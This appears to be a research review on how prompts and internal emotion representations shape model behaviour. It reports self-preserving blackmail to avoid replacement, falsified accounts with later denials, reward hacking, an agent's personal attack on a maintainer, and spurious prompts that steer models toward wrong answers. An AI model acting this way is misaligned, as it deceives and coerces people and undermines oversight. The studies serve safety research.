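In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues had four models prepare a company's annual accounts. They warned the models in the system prompt that the board would replace the agent if the company made consecutive losses. All 40 reports for the two profitable years were correct, so the models could do the task. In the three years with losses, 31 of 60 reports showed a false profit.

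### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something inside a model that could connect a threatening situation with bad conduct. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

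The researchers then passed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They averaged these over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for that emotion. Finally, they subtracted the average across emotions:

*v*(desperate) = mean activation for "desperate" stories − mean activation across all emotions

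The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The result is an emotion vector. As with the Assistant Axis, projecting the model's activations onto this vector shows how strongly the emotion concept is active at a given token.

The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes, from 500 to 16,000 milligrams according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. In a similar prompt, the user feels great whether the dose is 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams.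 The model's early layers showed no systematic difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger one.

These vectors represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, not a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, and found almost no correlation (0.11) between the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message and at the start of the reply. So a threat at the top of a system prompt doesn't necessarily keep a "fear" vector active throughout a conversation, though it could still have an effect later through attention.

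To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers first had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. They then used activation steering, which meant adding a vector to the model's activations while it processed an activity. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another would be chosen about 77% of the time. The added vector was half as long as the model's average activation at the layer where it was added (a steering strength of 0.5).

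### Functional and felt emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion concept makes the model behave somewhat as a person with that emotion might. They stress that this doesn't imply the model has subjective experience. When they describe the model as desperate, they mean that a measurable pattern is active and influences the output.

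Some researchers object even to the word "emotion". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent patterns found in Claude. It also argues that emotions in animals reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations only modulate its output. These are good reasons not to equate Claude's representations with human or animal emotions, but they don't settle whether a "desperate" vector can make an agent cheat.

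*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions or only words that tend to appear near emotional ones. One of the "desperate" stories is about an unemployed man who faces arrest and whose wife has left him. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words often found near it. Simple word statistics can pick up much of this signal without any model of what a desperate person would do. This objection weakens the evidence from stories and ordinary documents, but it doesn't apply to the Tylenol test, where the wording hardly changes, or to the steering experiments. The argument that the vectors represent emotions therefore has to depend mostly on those two sources of evidence.

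### Blackmail and reward hacking

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes what happened when the researchers steered an agent in a threatening situation. The model plays Alex, an e-mail assistant at a fictional company. From the company's e-mails, it learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The agent thus discovers the threat while working rather than receiving it from the operator.

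Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model was reasoning that it had only seven minutes left and deciding to blackmail the officer, and returned to normal when it went back to routine e-mail. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. These figures are for an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

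A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less. An operator therefore can't assume that every negative emotion makes an agent more dangerous, or that reducing one always makes it safer.

The second test involved reward hacking, in which a model meets the measure of success without doing the task. The researchers gave the model programming problems whose requirements it couldn't meet without cheating, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. In one run, the model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a fast solution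 that worked only for such lists. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating, while steering toward "calm" reduced it.

Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters along with the cheating. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning looked composed and methodical. Someone who monitored only the tone of the agent's text would have missed those cases.

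The steering experiments show that the vectors can cause bad conduct, but not how much bad conduct a written threat would cause. The researchers chose how much of a vector to add, and they added it to a scenario that already contained a threat. A prompt might activate the same vector much less. To test whether a threat acts through desperation, one could run the scenario with and without the news of the replacement, measure how much the "desperate" projection changes, and then steer by that amount. If this reproduced the change in blackmail, desperation would be a good explanation for it.

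### The original blackmail tests and newer models

The scenario with Alex comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a report Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, in which the models often faced replacement, and found that some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Claude Opus 4 did worst among the Claude models, blackmailing someone in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*.

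Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, notes two other findings of the 2025 report. Models sometimes used blackmail even when their replacement had the same goals, so they weren't only protecting the task. Explicit instructions not to endanger people made harmful actions less common but didn't eliminate them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of Anthropic's post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the main cause was probably a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems often do in science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI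 in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the persona account and matters to operators, who often give their agents new names.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but a perfect score means less if the developer has trained the model on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

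Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in three tests. This only reduced its average rate of misconduct on the tests from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choice. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. This third approach is more likely to work in new situations, because its training examples barely resemble the tests.

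### "Under Pressure" and permission to cheat

Anyone can put pressure on a model in words, while few operators can steer its activations. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of verbal pressure on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model was given four programming tasks with impossible constraints, such as summing any list in a fixed time without using a loop or a sum function. In each conversation, the first turn set the task, the second gave test results with one of eight emotional framings, and the third asked for a final answer. Each framing had 20 runs, five for each task.

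Usman counted how often the final answer used words suggesting honesty, such as "impossible", or words associated with shortcuts, such as "hardcod". He also checked for code that passed every visible test but failed some hidden ones. The table gives the number of runs out of 20.

| Framing | Honest wording | Shortcut wording | Passed only the visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 | 0 | 0 |
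| Curiosity | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shame | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pressure | 0 | 11 | 3 |

"Pressure" seems to have had by far the strongest effect, but that message also told the model that only the visible tests mattered and that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so the model may have been following instructions rather than reacting to pressure. Usman concludes that permission is a stronger trigger than stress. The "threat" framing warned that the project would be cut, not the model, and added that nobody was checking the hidden tests, so it also combined a threat with an opportunity to cheat.

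Another problem with the word counts is that the messages themselves contained some of the counted phrases. The pressure message included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which counted as shortcut wording, and the calm message included "cannot" and "general case", which counted as honest wording. A model that repeated its instructions would have produced much of this pattern. The hidden tests avoid this problem, but a difference of three runs in 20 could easily be due to chance.

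The framing does seem to have changed the code itself. The model's code passed all the hidden tests in nine runs with the threat and in one with the calm framing. No honest solution existed, so the passing code presumably broke the rules, for example by using a loop. But the calm message wasn't a neutral baseline, because it told the model that the constraint was impossible and asked for a truthful answer. A fairer test would compare a threat that doesn't mention unchecked tests with a neutral request to try again.

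Usman also looked for directions in the model's activations that distinguished each framing from the calm one. Urgency produced the largest internal change and pressure the smallest, the reverse of what the shortcut counts would lead one to expect. Adding the pressure direction made a larger Qwen model slightly more likely to choose a shortcut but made the 0.8B model less likely to. That test used only four prompts, so neither result is much evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

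### Artificial scenarios and suspected tests

The blackmail scenario is contrived, since an agent seldom learns within a few minutes that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible has a secret. Small changes to such a setup can also greatly change the results. When Hryszko ran a simplified version with one round of e-mails, Claude Opus 4 behaved coercively in only 2% of runs. Hryszko suggests that developers may have added safeguards since 2025, but he tested a model of the same name, so the simpler scenario is at least as plausible an explanation. Neither 2% nor 96% is an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

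Newer tests have the same limitation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found frontier models covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud in simulations. They warn against treating the rates as a ranking because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. Such a search can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is.

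Coercion by agents also happens outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an incident in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code submitted by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Nobody had threatened to shut the agent down, so the case supports concern about agents in general more than any claim about the effects of threats.

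A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. It might play along with an obvious story, which would make the results look worse than its real conduct, or behave well because someone is watching, which would make them look better. In the 2025 report, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. That is evidence for the second possibility, but the runs in which a model says it believes the scenario may differ in other ways. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but acknowledged that it might have suspected one without saying so.

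### Explicit threats in an agent's system prompt

Researchers have tested explicit threats in agents' system prompts but have not isolated their effect. In the accounting experiment by Lu and colleagues, the system prompt contained both the threat and a secret note saying that nobody monitored changes to the raw data. The published results compare profitable years with unprofitable ones, not the same prompt with and without the threat. An agent might falsify a loss because of the threat, or because the note made the task look like part of a story about fraud.

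The models' reasoning suggests that the threat mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had to change the figures "or I would have been decommissioned", and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about keeping its job. These reasons fit the behavior, though the reasons a model states can be inaccurate. When a user later asked whether the agent had altered the data, GLM-4.5 confessed, but the other three models denied it, even when shown evidence.

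Hryszko's study has a proper comparison but tests a weaker threat. He added one of three passages to the system prompt in the blackmail scenario and ran each version 200 times per model. The neutral passage gave facts about the company. The distrustful one said that colleagues doubted the AI's reliability and that a coming performance review would decide whether it kept its role. The trusting one described the AI as a valued collaborator.

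Only Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved often enough for a useful comparison. It acted coercively in 41.5% of runs with the neutral passage, 37.5% with the distrustful one and 19% with the trusting one. The job threat in the distrustful passage made no significant difference, and given the sample size, an increase of more than about six points is unlikely. But the e-mails revealed the plan to replace the agent in all three conditions, so the passage added a vague threat where there was already a definite one. The trusting passage also told the model that it was not being tested, which may explain some of the drop in coercion.

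The distrustful passage changed what some models wrote in their private notes. The share of GPT-4o's notes that mentioned self-preservation rose from 54% to 77.5%, although the model never acted coercively. Hryszko argues that such notes reveal a tendency that safety training has suppressed. A simpler explanation is that a model will write about a performance review when it has been told about one.

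Lu and colleagues also tested stronger wording about shutdown on three small models, using written dilemmas with an ethical option and a self-preserving one. In an added passage, they told the model that its mission mattered most and that after a shutdown it would become an "inactive, useless entity". Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 4.1% to 9.9%. The original dilemmas already involved a threat to the model, so these figures show the effect of emphasizing that threat. They also told the model what to value, so this test again mixes a threat with an instruction.

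The same study also reports much higher rates, which need more cautious interpretation. In the main test, Lu and colleagues asked for both a "superficial" thought to show users and a "true inner" thought that nobody would see. This comes close to asking the model to write a character with something to hide. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 92.7% of its inner thoughts but only 0.9% of its superficial ones. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in 45.9% of its inner thoughts, about 11 times as often as when it gave a single answer.

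Adding a threat against cheating did not reliably prevent it. When the system prompt for the accounting task also warned that the agent would lose its job if it acted unfairly, GLM-4.5 stopped falsifying reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro still falsified them in all five runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 in four and Qwen3-235B in one.

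## How nonsensical and irrelevant prompts steer answers

Prompts unrelated to a task can change how well a language model performs it. In one recent experiment, system prompts about burnt scrolls and silent bells seemed to raise exam scores, as did prompts made mostly of random characters. Much of the gain probably came from readable instructions inside the prompts, such as orders to be brief, combined with a tight limit on answer length.

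### The older puzzle

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave several models that predate chat models a few training examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used more than 30 handwritten templates, some with helpful instructions and others with irrelevant or misleading ones. The models often learned just as fast with the irrelevant or misleading templates. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the meaning of the rest of the prompt. The evidence was mixed for models already trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the ones operators use now.

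Sclar and colleagues showed that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift a model's scores. In 2024, Battle and Gollapudi reported that one model did best on math problems when given a Star Trek framing produced by an automatic search. All these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### Is formatting sensitivity real?

Changing the labels of multiple-choice options from letters to numbers can reverse the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites this reversal but argues that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. Many tests count the most probable option label as the model's answer, as one of the studies of expert roles does. When the template makes the model likely to open with a full sentence, the most probable label is a poor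 guide to what the model would have written. Other tests look for an exact string, so they mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They marked the answers with the usual methods and then with another language model, which compared each reply with the correct answer. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would give, to 90%. With the judge, its average was about 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. That is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates, so the true range may be 1.7.)

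Hua and colleagues also measured how much the templates changed the order of the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

Here *K* is the number of models and *d* is the change in a model's rank between two templates. If the top two of four models swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average ρ rose from 0.30 with label probabilities to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA's PhD-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

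So the objection holds for averages on easy questions, but less well for individual questions. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Answers to 73% of the questions got the same mark under every template, but this fell to 52% on GPQA, which Gemma 2 had answered. The template could therefore determine whether the model was right on nearly half of the GPQA questions. These gains and losses largely cancel in the average, as they did when Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you to".

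The templates in this study all described the task, so the results don't show whether a prompt about something else can change a model's performance.

### Searching for spurious prompts

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that don't mention the task at all. They call a prompt spurious if it is unrelated to the task but still changes how the model performs it. The search needs only the target model's answers and an answer key, with no access to the model's activations. It has five steps:

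1. A generator model, Qwen3.5 27B, writes 24 candidate prompts of 45 to 180 words. Its instructions forbid any mention of the task, along with words such as "correct" and "verify", and for math problems they ask for a mysterious tone. Each candidate must still tell the target model to answer the user's question and put the answer on a final line in a fixed format.
2. A word filter rejects candidates with forbidden terms. For math, these include "equation", "calculate" and "number".
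3. The target model answers a set of training questions with each remaining prompt. The prompt's score is the share of correct answers.
4. The generator turns the five best prompts into 24 new ones, which go through the same filter and scoring. This happens three times, mostly with fresh questions.
5. The target model answers a separate set of validation questions with the best candidates. The prompt with the highest score wins, and the researchers then measure its accuracy on test questions that the search never used.

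A full search tries about 96 prompts. One winning prompt for grade-school math casts Qwen3.5 27B as an archivist who burns each inquiry until a single charred symbol is left. The prompt forbids describing the smoke, calls for words that are "minimal and heavy", and ends with the format for the final answer.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over seven benchmarks in math, science, medicine and murder mysteries. Zero-shot chain of thought is an instruction to reason step by step. PromptWizard automatically writes prompts specific to the task.

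| Target model | Chain of thought | PromptWizard | A spurious prompt per benchmark | One spurious prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The gain from spurious prompts over chain of thought was large in the two bigger models and small or negative in the other two. Only Qwen3.5 27B clearly did better with them than with every alternative tested.

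### Steering toward chosen answers

Batorski and colleagues also changed the search to reward prompts that led to wrong answers, to the first option, or to numbers of a certain kind, instead of correct answers. They compared the resulting prompts with direct commands, such as "Always pick the first answer". The table shows how often, in percent, the largest and smallest models gave the intended kind of answer.

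| Goal | Questions | 27B: direct command | 27B: spurious prompt | 0.8B: direct command | 0.8B: spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | GPQA | 92.2 | 99.7 | 51.1 | 68.2 |
| A wrong answer | GPQA | 71.1 | 72.2 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| An even number | Grade-school math | 89.5 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| A prime number | Grade-school math | 65.7 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| A number below 10 | Grade-school math | 78.0 | 18.3 | 21.8 | 28.0 |

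Steering toward option A worked best. Qwen3.5 27B chose A at least 98.9% of the time on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. OLMo chose A on 73.7% of OpenBookQA questions with the spurious prompt but on only 24.4% with the direct command, about the same rate as if it had ignored the command. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers searched through dozens of spurious prompts but tried only one wording of the command.

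The prompts meant to produce wrong answers were less impressive on GPQA. Qwen3.5 27B was wrong about as often as a model guessing among four options, which would be wrong 75% of the time.

For the number constraints, spurious prompts did better than direct commands in only six of the 12 comparisons, all in the two smallest models, although Batorski and colleagues write that direct commands were usually weaker. With the prompts for prime numbers, all four models gave a prime between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time. Such similar rates would be expected if the prompts had no effect, but the researchers don't report how often the models give primes without steering.

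### How unrelated the prompts are

The word filter blocks certain words, but the prompts can still convey their meaning. The prompt for option A describes a cave in which only the first breath is visible and adds that, when options appear, "the first one is the only presence felt". The generator's instructions had suggested similar phrases, such as "seize the foremost truth". In the prompt for prime numbers, the result must not be able to be "arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to the definition of a prime. These prompts are riddles about the desired answer, and Qwen3.5 27B seems to have solved the one about the first breath but not the one about primes.

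Many prompts meant to raise accuracy also describe the task indirectly. One for GPQA describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot, and so resembles a multiple-choice question. Batorski and colleagues tried to show that their prompts were unrelated to the tasks by comparing numerical representations of the prompts and the task descriptions. The spurious prompts were about as dissimilar to the tasks as random texts were, such as one about restoring a lighthouse lens. But this comparison can easily miss a shared structure when the subjects differ, as with tiles and graduate-level chemistry.

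### What could explain the gains

A simpler possible explanation for the higher accuracy is that Batorski and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. Chain-of-thought prompting encourages long answers, and a model that reaches the cap before giving its final answer presumably gets no credit, even if its reasoning is good. Many of the winning prompts instead tell the model to answer in few words or with only a letter.

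The results fit this explanation. Qwen3.5 27B gained nothing on OpenBookQA, where it scored about 96% with either kind of prompt. It gained 21 points over chain of thought on GPQA and 25 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions usually require more working. With chain of thought, it scored only 33% on GPQA, not far above guessing.

The single prompt for all seven benchmarks is even better evidence. For Qwen3.5 27B, the winning prompt calls for "a strict output filter that removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and for nothing but an option label or a value. It did as well as the seven specialized prompts, and it makes sense as an instruction. An operator who wanted short answers might write something similar.

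An order to be brief can't fully explain the gains. One winning prompt for MATH500, a set of competition math problems, asks Qwen3.5 27B to play a scribe and describe the scratch of the quill, which should use up tokens. Yet the prompts for that benchmark averaged 46%, compared with 33% for chain of thought. Batorski and colleagues don't report how long the replies were or how many reached the token cap, and they didn't test a plain instruction to answer briefly. Adding that test and raising the cap to several thousand tokens would show how much of the gain remains.

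Batorski and colleagues say they added the same final-answer format to prompts written by hand, so answer parsing probably doesn't explain the gain. But it may explain much of the poor transfer between benchmarks. With prompts that the search found for OLMo on medical questions, three models scored 14.2%, 0.1% and 2.0% on grade-school math. The winning multiple-choice prompts published in the paper mostly ask for an option letter, and these math problems have no options. On medical questions, though, the two smallest models scored almost the same with math prompts as with medical ones.

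Transfer between models is harder to judge. In five of six cases, the two smallest models scored 1 to 5 points lower with prompts found for OLMo on the same benchmark than with their own prompts. In the sixth, the drop was 15 points. But spurious prompts had helped these models little or not at all, so the mostly small drops are weak evidence that the prompts transfer.

Some of the test sets are small, with 100 questions for MATH500 and, judging by the scores, 90 for GPQA and 50 for the murder mysteries. Their standard errors are about 5 to 7 points, so chance could explain many of the differences in the smaller models. But it can't easily explain Qwen3.5 27B's rise from 83.1% to 92.0% in grade-school math, because that test has more than 1,000 questions.

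The small number of questions is a bigger problem for Batorski and colleagues' claim that the full structure of a spurious prompt is important. They built up a prompt for the murder mysteries one component at a time and found the highest accuracy with all of them. But adding two of the components lowered accuracy, and the smallest Qwen model scored less than 10 points above chance even with the full prompts. On 50 questions, that is fewer than five correct answers above chance to divide among seven components.

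The test questions played no part in the search, so selecting among many candidates doesn't inflate the test scores as it did in the EmotionPrompt study. But the scores describe the best prompt found, not a typical strange prompt. When Batorski and colleagues replaced the generator with a model of only 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy on grade-school math fell to 79.3%, below the score for chain of thought.

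### The gibberish test

To find out whether spurious prompts need to make sense, Batorski and colleagues had the generator write prompts in which at least 65% of the tokens were meaningless, such as "zq!7-aa" and "tkkvra". They tested these prompts only on GPQA. When the goal was accuracy, gibberish did as well as readable prompts. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with a readable prompt, a difference of less than one question. When the goal was to make the model choose option A, it did so 56.7% of the time with gibberish and 99.7% with a readable prompt.

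However, the gibberish prompts weren't entirely meaningless. The published example for accuracy also contains the phrases "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more", and ends with an instruction to give the option letter after "Final answer:". A model that ignored the gibberish would still have clear instructions to reply with a single letter. With a cap of 256 tokens, those instructions alone might produce the whole gain.

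This also explains why gibberish couldn't force the model to choose option A. The readable prompt conveyed the idea of being first, whereas the gibberish prompt had only hints such as "Emit ^0". One control is to delete the meaningless tokens and run only the remaining English words. If the scores stayed the same, the gibberish would have contributed nothing.

The experiment therefore isn't the hard case for the persona account that a truly meaningless string would be.

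### When people type nonsense

A person who types nonsense into a chat hasn't chosen it by testing 96 versions against an answer key. The model's reply may challenge the message, fail to address the problem, or treat the nonsense as if it made sense.

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, describes Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, a test of how language models respond to nonsensical questions. Its 100 questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but have no sensible answer. One, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colors of its financial dashboards. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense.

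The rate of clear pushback on nonsense prompts ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen3.5 397B reached 78%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time. The published results don't cover models released since GPT-5.4.

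In several model families, the versions that reasoned before answering pushed back on nonsensical prompts less often than those that didn't. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer.

These scores depend partly on style. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the benchmark does not separate the ability to detect nonsense from a habit of refusing to engage. A model that points out the problem and then tries to help gets only partial credit, although some users would prefer that reply. The critique also notes that models score higher the more often they agree with the top models, with a correlation above 0.95. This correlation adds little, because the top models nearly always push back, so a model that agrees with them is also pushing back. A bigger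 concern is that the top scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the three judges.

False statements are more common than pure nonsense, and models handle them less clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned exam questions into false statements in five languages and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources on it or a professor asked for academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors, and most models pushed back less often in these cases than when asked directly. They were also less likely to challenge a statement from a textbook than one from a friend.

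In 29.4% of all replies to students and professors, the model both disputed the statement and affirmed or praised it, usually starting with the affirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The researchers tested replies on 300 people and found that ambiguous pushback may fail to correct a false belief. An operator who checks only whether a reply contains a correction could overestimate how well the model informs users.

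Users can also be mistaken about the model itself. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which people asked a chatbot for something it couldn't do. Sometimes the chatbot refused, gave a qualified answer or steered the user to a different task. At other times it attempted the task without mentioning any limits, or pretended to have done it. Pretending is the most harmful, since the user may never discover the mistake. Neither this study nor BullshitBench has a separate category for asking the user what they meant, which is often the most sensible response to a garbled message.

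Nonsense can also affect how a model judges a text. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate increasingly strange versions of three plain sentences about a man in the rain, according to Malay Mail's *‘Ripe for exploitation’* (2026). Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated version included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the model's assessment of it. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, but it is a warning for anyone who uses language models as judges. The judge in the study by Hua and colleagues had an easier task, because it could compare each reply with the correct answer.

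Input with no readable instructions at all occasionally causes a different problem. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built prompts from randomly sampled tokens and looked for replies that were extremely long or repetitive. Such replies are too rare for simple sampling, so they raised the threshold in stages. At each stage they kept the prompts with the most extreme replies and sampled similar ones:

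probability = (share kept at each stage)^(number of completed stages) × share of the last sample above the final threshold

If Eshra and colleagues kept the top tenth twice and 30% of the last sample exceeded the final threshold, the probability of exceeding it would be 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.3%. They found extreme replies in all ten open-weight models they tested, and runaway length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 too. The probabilities varied greatly with the model and the method of sampling tokens, and the researchers warn that these figures are not estimates of how often extreme replies occur in everyday use. A cap on reply length would limit the cost of runaway replies.

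## Why multi-step and self-contradictory prompts fail

Most system prompts contain no nonsense, but a prompt made up entirely of sensible instructions can still fail. The simplest reason is arithmetic. If a model follows each of *n* independent instructions with probability *p*, it follows all of them with this probability:

P(all *n*) = *pⁿ*

A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time will follow all of them in 60% of replies when the prompt has ten instructions, and in 36% when it has twenty. On average it still follows 19 of the twenty, so an operator who tests one instruction at a time will see few failures. The table shows the percent chance that a reply follows every instruction.

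| Chance of following each one | 5 instructions | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59 | 35 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 77 | 60 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 95 | 90 | 82 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 99.5 | 99 | 98 | 90 |

To obey all twenty instructions in 90% of its replies, a model has to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that breaking one instruction doesn't change a model's chance of breaking another. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested this on 15 models with prompts that combined 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check every constraint. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged only 0.07, where 0 means no association. It reached about 0.5 for constraints that depend on the same feature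 of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentences. These shared failures concentrate the errors in fewer replies, which makes the formula too pessimistic.

Some failures affect the whole reply. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the achievable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Other models used much of their output limit for reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell below half at three constraints under the original limit and at five under a larger one.

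The value of *p* also falls as the operator adds instructions. In Vasileva's test, the average chance of satisfying any one of *k* constraints closely matched this formula:

*p*(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Models satisfied a constraint 72% of the time when it appeared alone, but only 41% of the time when it was one of eight. Raising 41% to the eighth power predicts that models would satisfy all eight constraints in less than 0.1% of replies, but they did so in 5.7%. This is probably because the average combines strong and weak models. If half the models followed each instruction 95% of the time and the other half 5%, the average would be 50%, which predicts success on all eight in 0.4% of replies, but the actual rate would be 33%. To use this formula, an operator needs figures for a single model and the specific instructions in question.

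### How many instructions a model can follow

The best-known measurement is the IFScale benchmark from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Given 500 words to include, the best model used 68% of them. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while Llama 4 Scout lost accuracy quickly and then leveled off at a low score.

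When the models had to include many listed words, they usually failed by leaving words out rather than by using a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 150 to 200 words, they omitted those late in the list more often than those near the start, but this difference shrank when the list had more than 300 words. Short replies may explain some of the omissions. When given 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so it would have needed to use a listed word about every three tokens.

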